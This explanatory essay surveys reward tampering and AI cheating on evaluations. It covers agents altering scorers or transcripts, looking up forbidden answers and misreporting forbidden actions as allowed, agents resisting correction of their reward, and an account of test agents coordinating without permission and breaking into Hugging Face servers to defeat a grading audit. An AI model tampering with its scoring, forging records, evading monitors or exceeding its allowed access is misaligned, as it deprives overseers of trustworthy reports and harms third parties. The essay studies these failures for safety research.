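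She may be able to detect faking from the scores. Candidates who fake have no reason to go past the mark, so their scores bunch at exactly 65. If true scores are evenly spread, about 5% of candidates fake their way to 65 when faking a point costs 2, and about 20% do when it costs 0.50. She would need to notice the bunching before relying on the results, and it would be less obvious if candidates disguised their faking by aiming for slightly different scores.

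When faking is free, a designer may be able to compare people's evidence instead. *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) considers organizations that share data to estimate an average. Collecting data is expensive, but inventing it is free. The mechanism compares each organization's data with everyone else's, then adds errors to part of the data it sends back. The more an organization's data differ from the others', the larger these errors are. If the others collect enough data and report it honestly, no organization gains by inventing its own. This guarantee does not cover a group that agrees to submit matching false data.

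## Why a capable AI system might tamper with its own scoring

Many AI systems learn from a score. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, a program computes a score called the reward, and training makes behavior that received a higher reward more likely. Developers also score finished systems to decide which ones to release. The reward has the same role as the payments to forecasters, and designers again tend to assume that the system can raise it only by doing the task.

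Suppose a company rewards a system for writing software that passes a set of tests. The system could interfere at four points.

| What it changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The task's result | It writes code that works only for the inputs in the tests |
| The data the scorer sees | It alters the log of test results |
| The scoring program | It edits the program to give every submission full marks |
| The people who rate it | It gives reviewers a false account of what the code does |

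*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as changing the process that computes the reward, or the information that process receives. Code that works only for the tested inputs does not count as tampering, because it did pass the tests. More thorough tests would expose such code, but they would not help if the system could edit the test log.

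### A robot that can change its counter

Suppose a warehouse robot has ten minutes to shelve crates and can shelve one a minute. A camera films the shelf, and a program adds one point for each new crate in the images. The robot could spend the first minute editing the program so that it adds 100 points a minute whatever happens. Or it could spend that minute setting up a screen that shows the camera five new crates a minute.

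| Plan | Crates shelved | Recorded reward | Score if the present program judges the predicted images | Score if the program judges the robot's beliefs about the crates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelves crates | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Edits the program, then does nothing | 0 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows the camera fake crates | 0 | 45 | 45 | 0 |

A planner that maximizes future recorded reward edits the program, because that plan earns 900. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause something if it can do so and doing so raises its reward. To find such goals, they draw a diagram with arrows from the agent's actions to everything those actions affect. If no path runs from an action through the scoring program to the reward, the agent gains nothing by changing the program. If there is a path, tampering may raise the reward, though it won't if, for example, the program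 already gives every outcome the highest score.

One fix is to have the robot judge its plans by its current reward function. It predicts the images that each plan would produce and scores them with the current program. If the robot edited the program, the images would show an empty shelf for ten minutes, which the current program scores at zero.

This robot would still fool the camera, because the present program gives 45 points for the fake images. The program needs another repair so that it scores what the robot believes about the crates instead of what the camera shows. A robot that has set up a screen can work out that the shelf behind it is empty. But if the program misreads some of the robot's beliefs, the robot can earn points by getting into a state that the program wrongly scores as success.

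### Letting people correct the reward

An agent that judges plans by its present reward function might also resist correction of a mistake in that function. In an example by Everitt and colleagues, a user wants an agent to collect diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly favors rocks. The user will correct the function if the agent passes by. An agent that considers how the correction would change its later behavior avoids the user and collects rocks, but one that plans as if its present goal would last forever has no reason to avoid the user, so it is corrected and collects diamonds.

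Alternatively, the designer can have the agent treat people's feedback as evidence of what they want. Fooling the raters would then only deprive the agent of information. But the agent might seek information in unwelcome ways, such as forcefully interrogating the user. The designer must also correctly specify how feedback relates to people's wishes, even when the agent has distorted that feedback.

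One assumption behind these results is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the function and would cooperate only with agents whose goals they liked, an agent could gain by changing it.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) implements the idea of judging changes by present values in working learning systems. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the system predicts how it would behave after training with that experience and without it. It scores both predicted behaviors with its current estimate of what is valuable, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

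In one simulated world, the task is to move a box up, but a faulty cell gives a bonus of 5 that the agent can collect repeatedly by moving the box down. An ordinary learner exploits the fault, while a modified learner keeps moving the box up. Across four small grid worlds and three simulated robots, the modified learners did about as well as learners trained on the true reward.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the system's estimates. If the estimates are always within 3 points of the true value, no experience the system accepts can make the predicted behavior more than 6 points worse. To get good estimates, Opryshko and colleagues first trained the system on data free of tampering. In a task where a bucket makes every tomato plant look watered, they also supplied a model of the world that was unaffected by the bucket. Developers may have neither such data nor such a model for a complicated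 real task.

### Detecting false measurements

Developers can also take several measurements, just as a bet on the weather could use readings from several stations, but a capable system might falsify all of them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets to test whether a detector could notice such tampering.

The simplest dataset is based on an example in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show. ARC wants to distinguish predictions that the diamond will stay from predictions that someone will tamper with the cameras. In the dataset, the vault is part of a short computer program, and three measurements check for the diamond. Some programs remove the diamond but make all three measurements indicate that it is still there.

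The detectors learned from 5,000 programs with trustworthy measurements and 20,000 others whose measurements might be false, without labels showing which ones were. They started from a language model trained to predict the measurements, in the hope that a model that can predict the effects of tampering also contains information about the tampering. One method looked for programs whose measurements disagreed, which suggests a failed attempt at tampering, and learned what those programs had in common.

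Roger and colleagues measured how often a detector ranked a real success above a fake one, which guessing would do half the time. On the diamond dataset, four methods beat the simplest ones, but none matched a detector trained on the true answers. On a more realistic dataset, about whether code that passes its tests is correct, no method came close to a detector trained that way. The researchers constructed the fake successes themselves, so these results do not show how well the detectors would work against a system that tampers on its own.

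Later work had mixed results on a related problem. EleutherAI, a research group, trained models to answer accurately when a question began with the name Alice and to use an unreliable rule when it began with Bob. A detector that examined the models' internal workings distinguished the two cases with an average score of 0.95 on the same scale, where guessing scores 0.5. Detection was much worse on most tasks when EleutherAI later tried a different model. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, concluded that no detector they tried worked across all models and tasks, though they think the technique may be good enough when little is at stake.

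Even a fairly accurate detector can be hard to use if tampering is rare. Suppose a system tampers with 100 of 10,000 jobs, and a detector catches 90 of those but flags 5% of the honest jobs. The detector raises 585 alarms, and 495 of them are false.

### The argument from capability

These problems suggest a general argument that scoring becomes less reliable as AI systems improve. It has four premises:

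1. A guarantee of honesty covers only the actions in its model.
2. A more capable system has more actions available and can carry them out at lower cost.
3. The designer cannot list all of those actions.
4. The system pursues its score.

If all four are true, a mechanism that stays the same will eventually face a system that can profit by tampering with it.

The premise about guarantees is the safest, since it holds for every scoring rule and auction described so far. But a designer can sometimes prove something about a system's goals instead of its actions. The robot that judges plans by its present program has no reason to edit that program, even if it discovers many ways to do so. That guarantee still holds if the robot becomes more capable, as long as the assumptions about the robot and the world remain true.

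Greater capability does add options, but it also makes honest work more rewarding. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, consider a system that can always get the maximum reward of 1 by tampering, while honest work earns at most r on average. They prove that tampering is then better by at least 1 − r. If the system would receive nothing when caught, and honest work earns exactly r, tampering pays only when

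chance of getting caught < 1 − r

A system that succeeds honestly 60% of the time gains by tampering if the chance of getting caught is below 40%. If it improves and succeeds honestly 95% of the time, it gains by tampering only if that chance is below 5%. A more capable system may therefore have less to gain from tampering on the same task. But developers tend to give better systems harder tasks, which lowers their honest success rate again.

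Evaluators also struggle to anticipate everything a system might do. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models systems that use many software tools. In the model, each tool adds something to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, there are at least 55 things to check with 10 tools and 5,050 with 100. Evaluators who can run five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050.

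This calculation may be too pessimistic, because one test of the finished work can catch many different faults. The calculation also shows only that a system will neglect what nobody checks. Wang and Huang conjecture, but have not proved, that sufficiently capable systems will go further and damage the evaluation itself.

Designers can also block actions they have not thought of by restricting the robot's access. If the scoring program runs on a computer that the robot cannot reach, the robot cannot edit it. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defenses. The scoring program also needs camera images of the work, and a robot that can put crates on a shelf can probably put something in front of the camera. Restricting access is still worthwhile because it makes tampering harder and leaves fewer routes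 to monitor.

Another objection is that the mechanism need not stay the same while the system improves, because developers can use more capable systems to detect tampering. But detection depends on what the judge can inspect as well as on how capable it is. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026), judges that saw only a system's outputs accepted 88.6% of altered systems when the judge followed fixed rules and 94.1% when it was a language model.

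### Whether trained systems pursue the score

The most doubtful premise is that the system pursues its score. A planner designed to maximize recorded reward does, but most current AI systems acquire their behavior through training, and nobody directly programs their goals.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a sufficiently capable system would plausibly take control of its reward. It compares such a system to a bear that does tricks for fish. Once the adult bear realizes that it can take the fish from the trainer's hands, it has little reason to do the tricks. The comparison works only if training gives an AI system a desire for reward similar to the desire for fish that the bear had before it was trained.

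Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a capable AI system usually will not tamper with its own scoring. In his example, a person presses a button to reward an AI system whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the processes that led the system to put the trash away, and those are probably about trash, not the button. If the system later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it, because doing so would train the system to press buttons and less trash would end up in the can.

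Turner argues that training can select systems for getting high rewards without producing systems whose goal is reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main goal. If a system gets a reward exactly when it puts trash away, training selects for putting trash away just as strongly as for getting the reward.

Turner also observes that training cannot reinforce an action the system never tries. According to some theorems, a learner that explores every possibility will end up maximizing its reward, but a real system that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

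This protection is weaker when a system can easily tamper by accident. A system that does so once in a million attempts will do so about ten times in ten million, and training may reinforce the tampering each time. Turner suggests keeping the button out of reach until the system understands what pressing it would do. A system that cares about trash could then decline to press it.

Africa and Ting tested a case where models did not have to discover a way to tamper with their scores. They trained two small language models on three tasks and had the models grade their own answers. When the grade determined the reward, one model learned to give its summaries nearly perfect grades, overrating them by about 0.92 on a scale of 0 to 1. Their measured quality was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when an outside measure set the reward. The model still overrated its summaries by about 0.55 when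 it graded itself but the grade did not affect the reward.

The model did not need to want reward for the score to become useless. It gave a grade on every attempt, so training could reinforce high grades directly until giving them became a habit. Simple tampering can therefore emerge in a system that does not want reward, but a system that has never tampered would need some other reason to plan a complicated attack on its scorer.

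Turner's argument concerns training methods that reinforce behavior directly, without using a model of the world to plan. He says he has not analyzed systems that first learn from large amounts of text, as language models do. Such a system may have learned about rewards and tests before reinforcement learning begins. If it sometimes reasons about how to get a high score, and this reasoning leads to rewards, training can strengthen that reasoning.

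A system could also tamper with its score to serve another goal. Africa and Ting warn that a future model might inflate its grades to influence whether developers release it, even if the grades do not affect its reward. Turner adds in a footnote that the trash-collecting system might want control of the button to stop people from changing its goals. It would do this to protect its concern for trash, so the argument from capability could apply even to a system that did not care about reward.

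Ordinary training results cannot show whether a system pursues its reward or the task, because the same behavior usually achieves both. Turner's definition suggests a test in which the system must choose between them. The system is a reward optimizer if it reliably takes the reward and leaves the task undone, rather than completing the task for no reward.

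## What has been observed in AI systems

Several tests have let AI systems get credit for a task without doing it. Most of these tests involve agents, which are language models that can use tools, for example to open files or run programs. Agents often avoid doing the task, usually by looking up an answer they were supposed to work out. Some have also tried to alter the scorer or its records, but this is less common.

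### Opportunities planted by researchers

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on ten kinds of work, from mathematical research to board games. Each assignment implies that the user expects honest work, but includes a clue that leads to a way to avoid doing it. In one assignment, the agent must work out where a photograph was taken from what it shows, while another file contains the coordinates. Trying to read that file counts as cheating, but noticing it does not.

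Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. An agent's rate could also vary widely between kinds of work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cheated in every run of the calculation tasks but in none of the software tasks. The overall rate gives each kind of work equal weight, so a different mix of tasks would change it.

In nine of the ten categories, the main form of cheating is getting forbidden help, such as a rival's work or a chess program's moves. The results therefore show how readily agents break an assignment's rules, but provide little evidence about whether they would edit the program that scores them.

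Some agents may have misunderstood the rules. An earlier chess test by another researcher asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms, which an agent might reasonably take as permission to use a chess program. When Phan and colleagues instead asked agents to show their chess ability with other players, cheating fell sharply. Adding "Don't cheat!" or asking for the agent's own work often reduced cheating, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked for its own work. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a comparison of older models, found that OpenAI's o3 often gamed its tasks even when told not to.

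Misunderstanding cannot explain every case. In a protein design task, a checker rejected seven of Claude Opus 5's designs. The agent then wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy a colleague's designs, but opened the colleague's file in its next step. Agents that wrote that someone might be testing their honesty cheated no less than others.

### Cheating that nobody planted

Agents also cheat on tests that weren't designed to tempt them. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman searched old test logs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. They found that in 0.1% of runs on a well-known set of coding problems, agents succeeded by looking up newer versions of the code, and in 0.2% they succeeded by disabling checks. In one set of cybersecurity tasks, 4.8% of runs succeeded because the agent crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

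These rates are far lower than those in *CheatBench*, but they include only successful cheating that the search detected. *CheatBench* also counts failed attempts, tests newer agents, and gives them a way to cheat. Neither set of figures measures how often an agent cheats in ordinary work.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for attempted cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model it checked tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. AISI ran each of five models 475 times, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, or about 67, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. An AI monitor identified the attempts and may have missed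 some.

When AISI asked the models about these attempts, the models said they were wrong less than half the time. They often described a forbidden action as allowed, which may have been an honest mistake, so AISI uses the word "cheating" without assuming an intent to deceive. Asking a system whether it cheated is a poor check whether or not it means to deceive. Reading its written reasoning helps only sometimes, because models often cheated without mentioning it there.

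AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suggests that training details also matter. Phan and colleagues found that older models cheated less on matched tasks, even when they had found an opportunity to cheat. Both results could be right, because AISI compared a few recent models, which could hide a longer trend. Together they give only limited support to the idea that cheating rises with capability. AISI adds that even if more capable models cheat no more often, their cheating could do more damage and be harder to detect.

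### Three results from one test

Cheating can also make a test impossible to interpret. In June 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A system's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In some runs, the model extracted information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR then had to decide how to count those runs.

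Suppose a system makes ten attempts at long tasks. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three, and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 50% if the evaluator excludes those attempts, and 70% if the evaluator counts them as successes. The choice of how to treat cheating had a much larger effect on METR's estimate.

| How cheating counts | Success rate in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
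|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | 70% | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The highest estimate is nearly seven working weeks.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which underestimates a system that could have done the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the system credit for work it did not do. Discarding runs that involve cheating removes evidence unevenly if systems cheat more on harder tasks, and it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

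METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading systems, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had shared. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehavior was so obvious, since a company that detects and reports cheating would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if later models seemed to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A low rate of detected cheating can mean that a system is honest or that it hides its cheating well.

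### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym when they broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and return a hidden code as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the agents could do, and intended to isolate them from the internet and from one another.

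Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined the agents' messages and transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

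Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task cannot earn anything by honest work, so r is zero in Africa and Ting's inequality, and the agent does better by tampering unless it is certain to get caught.

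Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the hidden code for any task. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had not used the intended flaw. They considered three ways around this check, which resemble the factory manager's options of changing the event, the record or the scorer:

- replacing the target program with one they could exploit
- altering the transcripts
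- tampering with the grading

METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes. The agents believed there was an audit and put their effort into fooling it instead of working honestly, which was impossible for many of them anyway. METR saw no sign that they had found a general way to beat the scorer by July 13, the end of the period it examined.

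### Answers or information about the scorer

OpenAI and METR describe the purpose of the attack differently. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, and that they tried to find or steal them at Hugging Face. Press accounts in July, including Fortune (2026), also described a search for answers. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked.

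METR's explanation fits the later stages better. The agents could already produce the codes, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. They lacked a way to make a code look honestly earned, and they hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs would help. However, OpenAI reports that some agents had asked on July 8 for public material about the tests hosted on Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents were involved, so some may have wanted answers and others may have wanted to understand the scorer.

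Both organizations relied on the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete. METR also had too many transcripts to read, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyze most of them. It warns that these analyzing agents often made mistakes and may have described the behavior too charitably. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the analyzing agents misled it.

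### False entries in the transcripts

The two reports also seem to disagree about whether any tampering succeeded. METR found false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, or about 7%. These transcripts showed the agent running one command when it had run another. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but a subtler forgery would have been harder to notice.

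OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received, or OpenAI did not count the small tests. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims.

The reports agree that the agents were mainly trying to deceive automated graders. OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers. In the cases METR saw, agents that wrote about altering transcripts always gave the automated grader as their reason. But a false transcript could mislead a human investigator even if the agent meant it only for an automated grader.

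### How far the incident generalizes

METR found that agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. Of 533 agents that had already been using the message board for at least four hours, more than 90% quickly took part. This is not the rate at which agents in general would attack another company, because most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never joined the board. Those that did received requests from other agents and may have treated them as instructions.

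The test conditions also differed from ordinary use. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym test with the instructions and software it gives customers. Agents then compromised other systems at a rate that could be less than 1% of the rate in the research setup. OpenAI ran these experiments itself, and they tested only one kind of misbehavior. AISI also says that conditions differed from ordinary use in an August 2026 incident in its own tests, where it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters.

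Still, the incident shows that an evaluation can cause real damage. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Developers also rely on evaluations like this one when deciding how to release a model.

Incidents reveal actions nobody thought to test for, but they don't reliably show how often agents take them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) notes that researchers have found most known cases after the fact, in leading systems where controlled experiments are impractical. Tests with planted opportunities give rates, but only for the opportunities the researchers chose.

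### What training rewarded

The break-in also led OpenAI to review the models' training. It found that cheating had become more common during the runs that contributed to the incident. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behavior more likely. OpenAI says most of the cheating consisted of finding answers on public websites or in earlier versions of code.

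Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run in which agents had learned to address reviewers their instructions never mentioned and to add excessive disclaimers to earn an honesty reward. A more secure scoring program would not have stopped these agents, because they were influencing the judge's view of their work.

Phan and colleagues cite two controlled studies of whether small forms of cheating lead to larger ones. In a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, models rewarded for simpler gaming went on to tamper with their rewards. In a 2026 study by Qi and colleagues, some agents trained in deliberately vulnerable environments attacked outside systems in simulated tests to get higher rewards. These studies show that such training can produce tampering, but the researchers designed the conditions to make cheating possible.

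The agents tried forbidden actions, and some received rewards for them. This weakens one reason for expecting systems not to tamper, which is that training cannot reinforce an action they never try. The evidence does not settle whether the agents pursue reward for its own sake, because an agent that tries to raise its score in these tests may be following part of its instructions while ignoring the rest. The prompt in *CheatBench*'s photograph task tells the agent to get the highest score it can, and the instructions in ExploitGym say that an agent will fail if it uses any flaw except the intended one. The test that Turner's definition suggests would have to leave such instructions out.

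### Lower rates in later tests

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan introduced a tracker that includes a test for reward hacking, its term for raising a score without properly doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test uses 25 scenarios and repeats each version five times. Reward hacking in this test includes both tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a harmful way. In one example, an agent cleared storage space by deleting a large file that another team was using.

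OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Three other agents appear in both this test and *CheatBench*.

| Agent | Cheating rate in *CheatBench* | Reward-hacking rate in Gray Swan's test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 had a much lower rate than the other two agents in both tests, even though the tests use different tasks. This suggests that the gap reflects real differences between the agents rather than something specific to one test. Small gaps are weaker evidence of such differences. If Gray Swan ran each agent about 125 times, rates of 0.8% and 4.1% would be about one run and five runs, a difference that could easily be chance.

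The results do not show how much OpenAI's models have improved, because GPT-6 Astra, which had a rate of 47% in *CheatBench*, took a different test from the later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that GPT-6 Astra is much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as bypassing controls. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, questions this because OpenAI released the two models less than two months apart and may have trained them in similar ways. That is a reason to want independent tests, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false.

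Training against cheating may also teach systems to hide it. Mantas Mazeika, a co-creator of *CheatBench*, said in IT Brew's article *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* that developers may be inadvertently training models to evade their monitors. Repeating a test with new kinds of opportunities to cheat would help distinguish honest agents from those that have only learned not to cheat in familiar situations.

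### Forecasts and scoring rules

*CheatBench*'s tenth category asks systems to estimate the probability of an uncertain event, with and without information about what the user believes or has invested in. The score measures how far the estimate moves in the user's favor when that information is included. For example, a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 scores 25% because it covers a quarter of the distance to 1. The nine systems' average scores ranged from 9% to 35%.

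This tests misreporting, but the systems are not rewarded under a scoring rule and cannot change the event. Hudson's experiments with joint scoring rules are more relevant because the models could influence the events, though only through their forecasts.

The agents at OpenAI had many more ways to act than Hudson's forecasters, but nobody had designed their score to make honesty the best choice. An experiment could score tool-using agents with a proper scoring rule, or let them trade in a market, and give them access to the event or its record. Researchers could then measure whether the agents report honestly, change the event or falsify the result, and how that choice depends on the stakes and the chance of getting caught.
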